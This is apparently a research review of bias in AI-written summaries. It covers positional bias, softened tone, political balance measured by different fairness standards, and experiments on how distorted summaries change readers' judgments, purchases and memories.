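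In each layer of a language model, attention updates every token by mixing in information from other tokens. Most chatbots use a causal mask, which lets a token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that, in a simplified model, this mask favors the beginning of the input, whatever the input contains.

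A three-token example shows why. Suppose each token gives equal attention to itself and everything before it. After one layer, the third token is an even mix of all three, the second is half first token and half second, and the first is unchanged. When the third token mixes all three again in the next layer, its content becomes 61% first token, 28% second and 11% third. After another layer, the first token's share is 79%.

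Other parts of a real model counteract this. Positional encoding, which tells the model how far apart tokens are, tends to favor recent ones. Residual connections carry each token's own content forward from layer to layer. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) calculated that the three together often produce a U-shaped pattern of influence. Its predictions closely matched the measured influence of tokens in 30 combinations of model and dataset.

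Training also affects which positions a model favors. Wu and colleagues trained small networks to find a matching item in a list. A U-shape appeared when the right answer was always first or last in the training examples, but not when it could be anywhere. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in another paper titled *Lost in the Middle*, trained models from scratch on lists of 64 words. Models that had to recall the whole list tended to start from the beginning, while those that had to recall only the last few words favored the end. When GPT-2 models learned both tasks together, their recall was U-shaped.

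Salvatore and colleagues also linked the preference for the beginning to "attention sinks", opening tokens that receive a large share of attention even when they carry little meaning. Disrupting the sinks removed the preference and made the models worse at recalling whole lists, but did not affect recall of the last few words. However, a fix that works on one model may not work on another. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sinks in GPT-2 to three interacting components and argues that no single mechanism explains them in all models.

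Different training can reduce position bias, which suggests that training is part of the cause. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) trained Mistral-7B on questions whose answers depended on short segments within long texts, so that it would learn to use information from any position. The resulting model lost much less information from the middle. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) found a similar improvement in the model Hunyuan-A13B as it trained on more long texts.

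All of this explains how well a model can find or recall something, but none of these experiments tested how it decides how much space each document deserves. A model has to make that decision even if it can recall every document perfectly.

### Whether the effect has shrunk

Position now has little effect on how well models find facts. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2023 test with 20 documents, placing the answer in five different positions. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4. The test had 500 questions, so a two-point gap is about ten questions. Most models still did slightly better when the answer was at the beginning or end. Position mattered even less for DeepSeek models that reasoned at length before answering.

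Part of the apparent improvement since 2023 is probably due to the newer test being easier. Liu and colleagues surrounded the answer with the most relevant passages they could find that didn't contain it, while Li and colleagues used random passages. Even Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, had a gap of only 6.8 points in English. A model's gap was sometimes larger in other languages, reaching 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic.

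With longer inputs, the effect of position can change rather than disappear. *HELMET* (2024) tested models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that they generally did best with text near the end. In long inputs, they often did better with the middle than with the beginning.

The evidence on newer models' summaries is limited and mixed. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how 18 models summarized people's written opinions on ten social and policy questions, and reported order bias among other weaknesses.

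Xu, Wu and Chang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs*, tested nine models on sets of two or four videos, using the rotated orders described above. The models summarized each video separately, and the researchers measured how much of a human summary each model summary covered. For pairs of short household videos, GPT-5.4 favored the first, which received about 57% of the pair's combined coverage on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro favored the second, which received about 59%. With four videos, both models' biases nearly disappeared.

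Each setting had only 27 sets of videos, so chance could account for some of these swings. The prompt also asked for the same number of sentences about every video, which left the models little freedom to write more about one than another. The summaries could still vary in detail, and GPT-5.4's weaker summaries of the second video were often vaguer. One mentioned a pit stop and loose tires but left out the tire change.

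### What would settle the matter

The evidence lacks a test that reorders source texts and directly measures how the emphasis of current models' summaries changes. Researchers could collect several hundred sets of three documents, each on a different subject, that readers consider equally important. Each model would summarize every set in all six orders, repeating each order several times to show how much its summaries vary when the input stays the same. People would then match each summary sentence to the document it came from.

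If position had no effect, each of the three documents would get about a third of the summary on average in any position. If the first document got 40% and the others 30% each, the emphasis gap would be about 7 points, or two sentences in a 30-sentence report. The analysis should count each set of documents as one result, and some sets should be long enough to show whether the preference shifts from the beginning to the end.

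People should also summarize some of the same document sets in shuffled orders, because human memory favors the beginning and end of a list too. If their summaries shifted as much as the models' did, position bias would be a feature of ordinary summarizing, as Grawitch argues overgeneralization is. Some prompts should also state that the documents are in random order. If the models' position preference then disappeared, that would suggest they treat order as a sign of importance, which a user could correct with one sentence. If it remained, it would more likely come from how models process text, and a user would have to reorder the documents and compare the summaries to detect it.

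## Whether summaries shift tone and the balance of viewpoints

A passage's content, as well as its position, can lead a summary to give it too much weight. A summary might also play down anger or praise, or give one side of a dispute more space than the source does. Experiments show that models' summaries often change a text's tone, mostly by making it more neutral. It is less clear whether they also favor one political side, because the result depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

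### How often the tone changes

Alessa and colleagues had four small or older models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, two Llama 3 models and Phi-3-mini) summarize 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews from NPR and CNN. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labeled every source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. On average, 21.86% of summaries had a different label from their source. On reviews, the rate was between 14.5% and 16% for three of the models and 34.5% for Phi-3-mini.

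The table averages the four models' results. Each figure is a share of all summaries.

| Change in tone | Reviews | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Positive to neutral | 10.4% | 2.2% |
| Negative to neutral | 4.3% | 10.8% |
| Neutral to positive | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Neutral to negative | 0.6% | 7.9% |
| Positive to negative | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Negative to positive | 1.8% | 0.3% |

Nearly all the changes were to or from neutral. No model reversed the tone in either direction in more than 2.2% of its summaries. On reviews, changes toward neutral were more than five times as common as changes away from it. On interviews, the two rates were much closer (13% and 10%), which could happen if many interviews were on the border between neutral and negative, where small differences could change the label in either direction.

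If most of the original reviews were positive, positive to neutral would be the most common change even for a model that softened praise and criticism equally. The table therefore doesn't show that the models softened praise more than criticism.

Some of the changes are also probably labeling errors. When Alessa and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's labels with the star ratings of 500 reviews, 92% matched. If its errors on a review and on the summary were unrelated, exactly one of the two labels would be wrong in about 15% of pairs (2 × 0.92 × 0.08), which is about how often the Llama models appeared to change a review's tone. The real share is probably lower, because an ambiguous review tends to produce an ambiguous summary, and making the same mistake on both would not register as a change.

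Even when a change in tone is labeled correctly, it can be hard to judge whether the summary misleads. One reviewer praised a tablet's apps, speed and looks, complained about its storage and battery, and decided to return it. GPT-3.5's summary reduced the praise to half a sentence and kept most of the complaints. The review was labeled neutral and the summary negative. The summary changed the balance of praise and complaints, but a shopper who learned from it that the reviewer was disappointed and returned the tablet would not have been badly misled.

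### Attempts to preserve tone and coverage

Alessa and colleagues tested 15 remedies on three of the models, with uneven results. On reviews, all 15 reduced changes of tone for Phi-3-mini, the worst model, and the best of them cut the rate from 34.5% to 22.5%. All 15 made the smaller Llama model worse. For the larger Llama model, the best remedy made negative words less likely as the model wrote. It lowered the rate on reviews from 14.5% to 13.6%, or nine fewer summaries in 1,000, but raised the rate on interviews from 21.9% to 24.9%.

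The simplest remedy was a prompt telling the model to be unbiased, preserve the sentiment and cover the whole text. It was the only one that helped all three models on interviews, by about one percentage point each. On reviews, it raised the smaller Llama model's rate from 14.9% to 24%.

The researchers also measured primacy, and 5.94% of summaries met their test for favoring the first third of the source over the middle. Every remedy but one raised this score. The exception, a method that adjusts the randomness of a model's word choices as it writes, lowered Phi-3-mini's score on reviews from 5.4% to 4.2%.

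These results cast doubt on the score. In one remedy, the model summarizes each third of the text separately, using about a third of the total length for each. This should prevent the opening from taking up more than its share of the summary, yet the larger Llama model's primacy score on reviews rose from 7% to 15.1%. The average gap in similarity between the opening and the middle hardly changed (from 0.018 to 0.021). The gaps apparently became more uneven across reviews, so more of them crossed the fixed threshold.

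### Calmer news

Tools in everyday use also make news more neutral. For *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected 13,777 articles from 15 American news outlets and summarized each one with the summary features of Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet. The same automatic classifiers rated the articles and the 41,331 summaries.

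| Quality | Articles with it whose summaries had less | Articles without it whose summaries had some |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Negative language | 34.8% | 8.8% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |

The browsers differed most on anger. Edge reduced it in 73% of the articles that expressed it, Chrome in 53% and Comet in 42%. The summaries became calmer mostly through what they left out and how they worded the rest. Falsehoods can't explain much of the change, since the articles contradicted only 2.5% of the sentences in an average summary.

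Xia and colleagues count a loss of anger as an improvement, while Alessa and colleagues assume that any change of tone should be avoided. Which view is right depends on the article. If a reporter uses heated language about a budget vote, a calmer summary loses little. But if the article is about how angry residents are, or is a column arguing that they should be angry, the anger is part of its message.

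### When neutral means leaving out the worst

In a personal story, a change of tone can alter the meaning. In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) had three small open-weight models summarize interviews in which 154 Americans described their lives as chapters of a book. The interviews averaged about 3,500 words.

Three psychology students who worked with the interviews in their own research read eight of them in full and judged the summaries. They repeatedly commented that the models omitted or glossed over painful events. The summaries of one interview consistently left out a brother's death. In another interview, a woman talked at length about being molested as a child, but the summary did not mention it. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that safety training may have taught the models to avoid such subjects, but they did not test this.

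The summaries were also too positive about what they did include. The values the models listed most often were "resilience", "family" and "personal growth". The prompt may have encouraged this, because it asked the models to focus on how each person finds meaning in life and to list the person's core values. A plain request for a summary might have produced fewer uplifting themes, but the prompt doesn't obviously explain why a model would omit a brother's death.

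The changes also differed by race and gender. Summaries of white men's stories gained more positive words than summaries of some other groups' stories. When the prompt stated the speaker's race and gender, all three models became less likely to list self-awareness or personal growth as a value for Black men. The student judges found racial stereotypes only in summaries about Black people, and more gender stereotypes in summaries about men than about women. One Black interviewee said he or she grew up with few positive experiences of white people, and a model described this as a "hatred for white people".

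The judges' evidence on race and gender is thin. It covers only eight interviews, two for each combination of race and gender, and the judges gave identical ratings just 58% of the time. They also assumed at first that the summaries covered the whole interviews rather than only the life chapters, so Subbiah and colleagues dropped two questions about omissions. The complaint about painful events was still common after the researchers removed the comments affected by this mistake. The automatic measures cover all 154 interviews, and most of the differences they showed were small.

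### Two standards of balance

Researchers can compare a summary's tone directly with its source's, but they need a standard of fairness to judge its balance of viewpoints. Suppose 70% of a set of tweets support one side of a dispute and 30% support the other, and a summary gives each side half of its sentences. The summary is perfectly fair if each side should get an equal share, but it gives the smaller side 20 percentage points too much if the shares should match those in the tweets.

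Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, use "ratio fairness" for giving each viewpoint space in proportion to its share of the source, and "equal fairness" for giving every viewpoint the same space. Ratio fairness suits a shop owner who wants to know what most customers think, while equal fairness suits a voter who wants to understand both sides' arguments, particularly if one side posts more. Neither standard accounts for the quality of the arguments. If 70% of the source tweets repeat a rumor and 30% link to the evidence against it, the rumor gets 70% of the summary under ratio fairness and half under equal fairness.

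Zhang and colleagues tested whether nine models' summaries of tweets, reviews, court hearings and debates represented each group in proportion to its share of the source. They called a summary unfair if any group received less than 80% of that share. If a source is split 70/30, the larger group needs at least 56% of the summary and the smaller group at least 24%, so a 60/40 summary passes but a 50/50 summary fails.

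By this test, GPT-4's summaries were unfair to at least one group in 39% of cases for restaurant reviews, 75% for Amazon reviews and 97% for Supreme Court hearings. These rates partly reflect the number of groups, because a summary that covers more groups has more chances to underrepresent one. Restaurant reviews had three groups (positive, neutral and negative), Amazon reviews had five (one for each star rating), and a hearing could have ten (one for each speaker). The average shortfall per group was small, between 4 and 10 percentage points across the six collections.

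Zhang and colleagues found that human-written summaries did no better than GPT-3.5's. They compared 100 human-written summaries with the model's summaries of the same Amazon and restaurant reviews, using three ways of matching a summary to its sources.

| Matching method | Amazon: human | Amazon: GPT-3.5 | Restaurants: human | Restaurants: GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 95% unfair | 68% unfair | 68% unfair | 21% unfair |
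| Similar meaning (BERTScore) | 95% | 77% | 53% | 36% |
| Likelihood under a language model (BARTScore) | 92% | 93% | 56% | 64% |

The human summaries were less fair by the first two methods and slightly fairer by the third. The gap was widest when measured by shared words, perhaps because people reuse less of their sources' wording. People did not clearly keep their sources' proportions by any of the methods, which supports Grawitch's general argument that some of what researchers count against models is ordinary summarizing.

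Adding a definition of fairness to the prompt cut the share of GPT-3.5's summaries that were unfair from 73% to 67% for election tweets, and made almost no difference for restaurant reviews.

### How a fair summary becomes an unfair one

For an earlier generation of models, changing the standard for balance could reverse the conclusion about bias. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2024), in *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation*, had nine versions of BART, T5 and GPT-2 summarise sets of 20 political tweets, of which 75%, 50% or 25% were left-leaning. They split each summary into single opinions and used a classifier to label each as left or right.

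Their score simplifies to the left's share of the source minus the left's share of the summary, so it can be converted back into shares. The table gives these shares for the largest version of each model, before any extra training on summaries.

| Left-leaning share of the source | BART | T5 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 68% | 63% | 78% |
| 50% | 52% | 52% | 50% |
| 25% | 48% | 52% | 54% |

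Huang and colleagues conclude that the models lean left, because they underrepresented the right when most of the tweets came from the right. The bottom row is badly unfair if judged by proportion but nearly perfect if judged by equal shares. By the equal-shares standard, the models' worst failures are in the top row, where the left got too much. But a preference for equal shares can't fully explain the results, because the models pulled the right-heavy sets toward 50% more strongly than the left-heavy ones.

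Training the models to summarize tweets usually made the imbalance worse. After ordinary training, left-leaning views made up about 72% of the large BART model's summaries of tweet sets that were only 25% left-leaning, which fails by either standard.

The classifier had only two labels, so it had to count even a neutral sentence as left or right. If the models wrote many neutral sentences, the split would partly reflect how the classifier handles them. These models are also far weaker than current ones, so the results are more useful for showing how the standards work than for judging today's summaries.

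### Several news sources at once

Tests of newer models have given conflicting results on the political center. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, tested 13 open-weight models on 181 news events. Each event had three to nine articles, with at least one each from a left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publisher. One test used equal numbers of articles from each group. The table shows how a classifier labeled the summaries from the smallest and largest model in each family.

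| Model | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 41% | 21% | 38% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25% | 9% | 66% |
| Llama 3 1B | 31% | 20% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B | 38% | 5% | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 54% | 7% | 39% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 27% | 22% | 51% |

A balanced summary would be split evenly among left, center and right. For all 13 models, the center's share was much lower than a third, ranging from 4% to 22%. Huang and colleagues call this a polarization bias. But the source articles were labeled by publisher, while the summaries were labeled by a classifier based on their text. A centrist newspaper quotes politicians from both parties, and the classifier might label many of those sentences left or right in the original article too. Running the same classifier on the sources would show whether the summaries lost centrist content or the classifier rarely labels any text as center.

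The researchers also conclude that medium-sized models are the fairest, based on five measures:

- how many sentences are neutral in tone
- how equal the three leanings' shares are
- how closely the mix of leanings matches the source's
- how many of the people, places and organizations in the source the summary names
- whether it keeps the source's attitude toward them

No model did well on all five measures. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 72B had the most equal shares but the worst scores for matching the source's mix. A difference in labeling is a more likely cause than a conflict between the two standards of balance. The researchers labeled single sentences for one measure and whole summaries for the other, whereas the two standards required the same thing in 75 of the 181 events, which had exactly one article from each leaning. A ranking that depends on whether sentences or whole summaries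 are labeled is of little use for choosing a model.

Prompts that asked for fairness had mixed effects. A step-by-step guide to representing each viewpoint improved summaries most consistently, while telling the model each publisher's leaning was less effective. None of the four prompts did much to preserve the source's attitude toward the people it mentioned. In all three families, summaries kept fewer names when the prompt asked for fairness.

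Unlike Ma's test with abortion news, this one found no statistically significant effect of which article came first in any of 195 comparisons. But about ten should have been significant by chance alone, which suggests that the tests were too insensitive. They may have treated summaries of the same articles as unrelated, as Ma's analysis did.

### The opposite result from a different judge

Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, found that summaries move toward the political center. They had nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, summarize 1,000 news articles in about 100 tokens each. The articles were divided equally among left, center and right. Gemini 3 Pro then labeled the summaries. When the prompt asked for a faithful summary, only 38% to 44% of the summaries received the same label as the source article, compared with the 33% expected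 from guessing. Gemini labeled most of the mismatched summaries center.

Here too, the labels may explain much of the result. When Kennedy and colleagues had the models label full articles, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, got 48% right, and all the commercial models, including Gemini 3 Pro, chose center too often. A model that often labels slanted articles as centrist will do the same with slanted summaries, even if the summaries are faithful.

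One classifier rarely labeled summaries as center, while another judge gave nearly all of them that label. The two studies used different models and tasks, but both took their left, center and right labels for the sources from AllSides. Differences between the judges probably explain the disagreement more than differences between the summaries do.

Xia and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using the same method to label each article and its summary. They also found a shift toward the center. On average, 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones received less slanted summaries, and 95% of neutral articles received neutral ones. This is the strongest evidence because it comes from tools that people use, and a constant lean in the labeling would affect both articles and summaries.

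### One-sided answers to debate questions

A tool that summarizes a given article neutrally may still be one-sided when it chooses its own sources. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested AI search engines and research agents on debated questions. The answers were often one-sided and highly confident. The research agents were less overconfident than the search engines but remained highly one-sided.

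This is consistent with the finding that browsers make news more neutral, because a browser only has to shorten one article it is given. A research agent can tilt its answer when it searches, by finding mostly one side's documents, or when it writes, by ignoring some of what it found. If it found nine documents for a claim and one against, a lopsided answer would reflect that balance. Venkit and colleagues also found that only 40% to 80% of citations were accurate, depending on the system, so the cited documents may not be as one-sided as the answer.

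Asking for a separate summary of each side avoids the question of how much space each deserves. In *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives*, Deas and McKeown (2024) gave 11 models and other summarization systems about ten passages of mixed political opinion and asked for one summary of the left's view and one of the right's. Political science students rated GPT-4o's summaries above the human-written ones for conveying each side's stance, how strongly it held that stance and its reasons. They were also twice as long as the human-written ones, which probably helped most with the reasons. Automatic tests suggested that all the models had trouble staying faithful to the intended side.

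### Whether the shifts favor one party

The summaries did not lean in a consistent political direction across these experiments. The older models favored the left when summarizing tweets that were mostly from the right. Most of the 13 newer open-weight models produced more right-labeled than left-labeled text from balanced news, but the smallest Qwen model did the reverse. Kennedy and colleagues found that models told to slant a summary were more successful at slanting it left than right. This finding again depends on Gemini 3 Pro's labels, and it shows only what models can do on request.

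The best evidence for a consistent direction comes from the browsers. They softened articles' attitudes toward the two parties at different rates:

| Attitude in the article | Number of articles | Share with a more neutral summary |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable to Democrats | 752 | 34.9% |
| Critical of Democrats | 2,136 | 33.3% |
| Favorable to Republicans | 835 | 41.2% |
| Critical of Republicans | 4,203 | 22.6% |

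The browsers' summaries softened praise of Republicans nearly twice as often as criticism of them. The gap appeared in all three browsers and all 19 topics, so it doesn't come from one company or one issue. It was largest in Edge (53% of praise and 24% of criticism) and smallest in Comet (31% and 20%). Edge was also the only browser that toned down right-leaning articles much more often than left-leaning ones.

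Whether this harms Republicans depends on whether one counts the total criticism or compares it with the praise. Because critical articles were much more common, the browsers softened about 950 of them and only about 340 favorable ones. Leaving aside the few neutral articles that gained a slant, fewer summaries than articles were critical of Republicans. But favorable items fell by a larger proportion, so the ratio of critical to favorable items rose from about 5 to 1 to about 6.6 to 1.

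The gap might also come from the articles. Xia and colleagues read a sample of them and suggest that writers may express support and criticism differently. A favorable article might rely on admiring adjectives, which a summary drops, while a critical one might report a criminal charge, which a summary has to keep.

Labeling errors could add to the gap. If the classifier had wrongly marked 100 neutral articles as favorable to Republicans and another 100 as critical, the mistakes would make up 12% of the articles marked favorable but only 2% of those marked critical. When those neutral articles got neutral summaries, the browsers would appear to have softened them. Labeling errors can't be the whole explanation, because articles favorable to Democrats were even rarer, yet the browsers softened them only about as often as articles critical of Democrats.

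### Separating the summary from the measure

A better test would use matched articles. Researchers could take a news story about a politician, swap the party and the names, and have the same model summarize both versions many times. Since both versions would contain the same praise or criticism, the wording could not explain a difference in how often the summaries softened it. Some stories would become implausible after the swap, so researchers would need invented or little-known politicians.

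People would have to judge at least some of the results. Deas and McKeown found that two common automatic measures gave higher scores to summaries of the left's views, while two others gave higher scores to summaries of the right's. Simple word overlap showed few such differences, which suggests that the models behind the four measures have political leanings. Their automatic scores for stance and intensity also barely correlated with the students' ratings. The judges should include people from both parties and should rate the article and the summary separately, without knowing which is which.

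Researchers testing summaries of several sources should vary the mix of viewpoints, as the 2024 experiment with tweets did, and report the results by both standards. If the sources are evenly split, a model that always gives each side half the summary, one that copies the sources' proportions and one that favors the left would all look the same, unless the third model's preference were strong. They would be easy to tell apart on sets split 75/25 in each direction. Professional editors should summarize the same sets for comparison.

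## Whether distorted summaries change what readers conclude

A summary misleads a reader only if it distorts its source, the reader accepts the distortion without noticing it, and the reader's beliefs or choices then change. Any of these conditions can fail. If a summary of the dulaglutide trial omits the 26-week limit, a doctor who knows the trial will remember the limit anyway, and a patient who has no say in the prescription may believe the summary but do nothing differently.

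There is strong evidence that summaries differ from their sources, at least for some models and tasks. There is also good evidence that wording, tone and false details can influence readers, but it comes from experiments on single sentences, hand-picked summaries and deliberate errors. No published experiment appears to have given people an ordinary sample of models' summaries and tested whether the distortions changed their decisions.

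### How broadly people read a general claim

The 2025 experiment on scientific summaries counted broad claims but did not test how people read them. Peters, Chin-Yee and three other researchers later tested this in *Generics in science communication*. Their participants were 192 laypeople, who had at most an undergraduate degree, and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, mostly psychologists and biomedical researchers.

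Each participant read 18 one-sentence research conclusions, six as generics, six in the past tense and six with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests that"). Each person saw one version of each conclusion, chosen at random. On five-point scales, participants rated how widely the conclusion applied, how credible it was, and how likely they were to do something with it, such as read more or share it. The researchers also collected 50 sets of ratings from ChatGPT-5 and 50 from DeepSeek-V3.1.

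The table gives the differences in points.

| Comparison | How widely it applies | Credibility | Likelihood of using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense compared with generic | −0.36 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hedged compared with generic | −0.30 | −0.14 | −0.07 |
| Psychologists compared with laypeople, on generics | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| Biomedical researchers compared with laypeople, on generics | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.17 (not significant) |
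| ChatGPT-5 compared with laypeople, on generics | +0.25 | +1.05 | +0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 compared with laypeople, on generics | +0.53 | +0.69 | +0.42 |

Generics therefore sound broader than the same findings in the past tense, which counts against Grawitch's view that many of the changes in the 2025 study were harmless. Generics also sounded slightly less credible, so a summary can keep the past tense for accuracy without losing credibility.

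The change of tense mattered more to experts than to laypeople. From the generic to the past-tense version, psychologists' ratings of breadth fell by 0.49 points more than laypeople's, and biomedical researchers' by 0.24 points more. A rough calculation from these figures and the group sizes puts the drop at about a quarter of a point for laypeople, half a point for biomedical researchers and 0.7 points for psychologists. Experts seem to treat the past tense as a signal that a finding is limited to the people studied. A summary that changes "was" to "is" removes this signal, which laypeople partly overlook.

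The same calculation suggests that laypeople found the two versions about equally credible, and that the past tense's small overall advantage came from the experts. The models' ratings of breadth hardly changed with the tense.

The researchers also asked which of four wordings would best report a statistically significant, medium-sized benefit from a treatment. Among the human participants, 64% chose "this study suggests", 16% chose the past tense and 6% chose the generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, and its stated reason was often that the generic was direct and easy for non-experts to use. DeepSeek-V3.1 chose "this study suggests" 56% of the time.

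People preferred "this study suggests" but rated hedged claims as less credible. This may be because the hedged versions in the survey also included "might", which many participants criticized as too vague. Some also found "suggests" misleading because it could make a solid result sound doubtful.

The wording a model chooses in a survey may not predict how it writes. In the 2025 experiment, an earlier DeepSeek model more than doubled the number of generalized conclusions in medical abstracts, but its successor favored the cautious wording in the survey.

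The models' ratings show that a model is a poor substitute for a human reader. On a five-point scale, ChatGPT-5 rated generics a full point more credible than laypeople did. Lee and colleagues' test with company filings measured how far a summary shifted a model's financial outlook, so it can't show how far the same summary would shift an investor's.

Participants rated isolated sentences and never saw the studies behind them. Someone who rates a generic as applying to most people may only be reporting what the sentence means, without believing it. The researchers acknowledge that their questions did not fully separate interpretation from belief. The third rating measures only a stated intention, so the experiment doesn't show whether broader wording changes what people do.

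### Hand-picked summaries and buying decisions

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) added a test of people's choices to their earlier study of tone. The new experiment used neutral or negative product reviews whose model-written summaries were positive. Some participants read the original reviews and others read the summaries.

People chose the product 83.7% of the time after reading an AI summary and 52.3% of the time after reading the original, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more. The paper's abstract describes people as "32% more likely" to purchase, but the difference is about 31 percentage points, which is a relative increase of 60%.

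The 52.3% is harder to interpret because two accounts of the experiment differ. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that 70 participants said whether they would buy the products. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* describes a choice between two manufacturers of the same kind of product, such as a kettle or a video doorbell. If ScienceBlog is right, 52.3% is close to chance, and the experiment would show that a more flattering description helps a product beat its rival, not that it persuades people who would otherwise buy nothing.

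The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of tone. A summary is shorter and tidier than a customer's review, and either difference could make the product more appealing. A third group could have read summaries that kept the original tone. If those readers had also chosen the product more often than readers of the reviews, tone could not have been the whole explanation.

The statistics may overstate the certainty of the result because the test treats every choice as independent. The reported test statistic and percentages are consistent with about 700 choices, or ten per person. Ma's analysis similarly treated summaries of the same articles as independent. But the gap is so large that an analysis accounting for repeated choices by the same person would probably still find an effect.

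The bigger problem is that the researchers picked summaries with extreme changes of tone, as UC San Diego reports. In Alessa and colleagues' original data, only about 4% of review summaries were positive when the review was not. If those 4% raised purchases by 31 points and the rest had no effect, the average increase across all summaries would be just over one point. Even that could be too high, because the models toned down praise more often than they added it, and weaker praise might discourage buyers. The headline "Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something" therefore doesn't follow from the experiment.

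Alessa and colleagues added the experiment after a peer reviewer objected that the first version never tested whether changes of tone affect anyone. The reviewer also asked how much alteration it takes to matter, and they agreed that this remains unknown. They did not add the comparison with human-written summaries that the reviewer requested. They argued that human summaries aren't a practical alternative at the scale on which companies use models, so the relevant question is whether the models' distortions are acceptable. That is a fair point for a company deciding whether to use a model, but without the comparison we don't know whether a person's summary would have influenced buyers in the same way.

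### Readers who see the source as well

A reader who also sees the source may be able to correct for the summary's distortions. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works in a preregistered experiment with 278 people and four products: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants imagined buying each product for a friend. They read the seller's description, then either an AI summary or customer reviews, then the other. After each step they rated the product and how likely they were to buy it.

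The summaries shifted people's opinions in the expected direction, and negative summaries had more effect than positive ones. This may be partly because everyone read the seller's description first. If it made most people like the product, their ratings had more room to fall than to rise.

Reading order mattered most. A summary influenced people more when they read it before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. When the two conflicted, opinions followed the reviews more closely, which was the opposite of what Wang and colleagues had predicted. The result suggests that reading the source can undo much of a summary's effect, even when the summary comes first.

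That protection depends on people reading the source. Everyone in the experiment had to look at both the summary and the source, but Wang and colleagues cite research showing that people who see an AI summary are less likely to click on the links that follow.

The conflicts in this experiment were also much starker than those in most models' summaries. Wang and colleagues made the negative versions by reversing the judgments in real Amazon summaries, changing a camera's "smooth menu system" to a "clunky" one, for example. A reader who opens the reviews will easily see that such a summary is wrong, but will find it much harder to notice that a summary gave complaints one sentence when they deserved two.

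Research by Govers and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues also cite, deals more directly with emphasis. AI summaries of polarized social media discussions led people to think the discussions were balanced, so giving each side equal space can mislead readers about how many people hold each view. However, people conformed more to the majority when they were shown the percentage of commenters who agreed with each view.

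### False details and memory

In the most widely reported experiment on readers, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) tested whether a misleading summary changes what people remember of an event they have seen. Their paper, *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, first examines how well AI models summarize video. They were concerned partly with policing, where officers may use AI summaries of recordings.

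For the first part, the researchers used two nearly identical 25-second animated clips in which a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that they asked two consumer AI systems for factual, neutral summaries, and that 19 of the 20 summaries didn't mention the collision. This is an extreme failure of emphasis, because the collision was the only important event in the clips. But 20 summaries of almost the same clip can't show how often models make this mistake with other videos, let alone with text.

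The researchers recruited 331 people for the memory experiment, according to 商傳媒's *AI摘要恐釀虛假記憶 喬治城大學研究示警法律應用風險* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Participants watched the accident, and 24 to 48 hours later they read either an accurate summary or one with misleading information. Those who had read an accurate summary answered correctly about the key details 83.6% of the time, compared with 44.8% for those who had read a misleading one. The 39-point gap includes any help from the accurate summaries, so it doesn't measure the harm from the misleading ones alone.

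The experiment tested false details planted in a description of a video, not a shift of emphasis in a text summary. Unlike an omission, a false detail gives the reader something specific to remember in place of what they saw. Sim and colleagues think leaving out the collision would probably affect people too, but the memory experiment doesn't establish that.

In one respect, the participants were harder to mislead than ordinary readers, because they had seen the accident and had a memory that could contradict the summary. Most people who read a summary of a research paper have never read the paper, so they have no such memory.

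Fewer studies used written sources. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which a conversational AI slipped small errors into its discussions with people, which increased false memories and reduced correct ones. The Deccan Herald reports that people who received misleading AI summaries or chats also remembered less of the true information from their reading and were less confident in what they did remember. This suggests that a few false statements can weaken a reader's memory of the rest of a text. But here too the researchers planted the errors, so the experiment can't show what happens when every sentence is true and only the emphasis is wrong.

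### Whether trust protects readers

There is little good evidence that people give less weight to summaries they distrust, or that a label saying a model wrote the text protects them. 商傳媒 reports that in the memory experiment, misleading summaries did as much damage when people knew that AI had written them, and that neither familiarity with AI nor trust in it made a difference. Wang and colleagues' participants consistently rated customer reviews as more helpful than AI summaries, even when the summaries had influenced them more.

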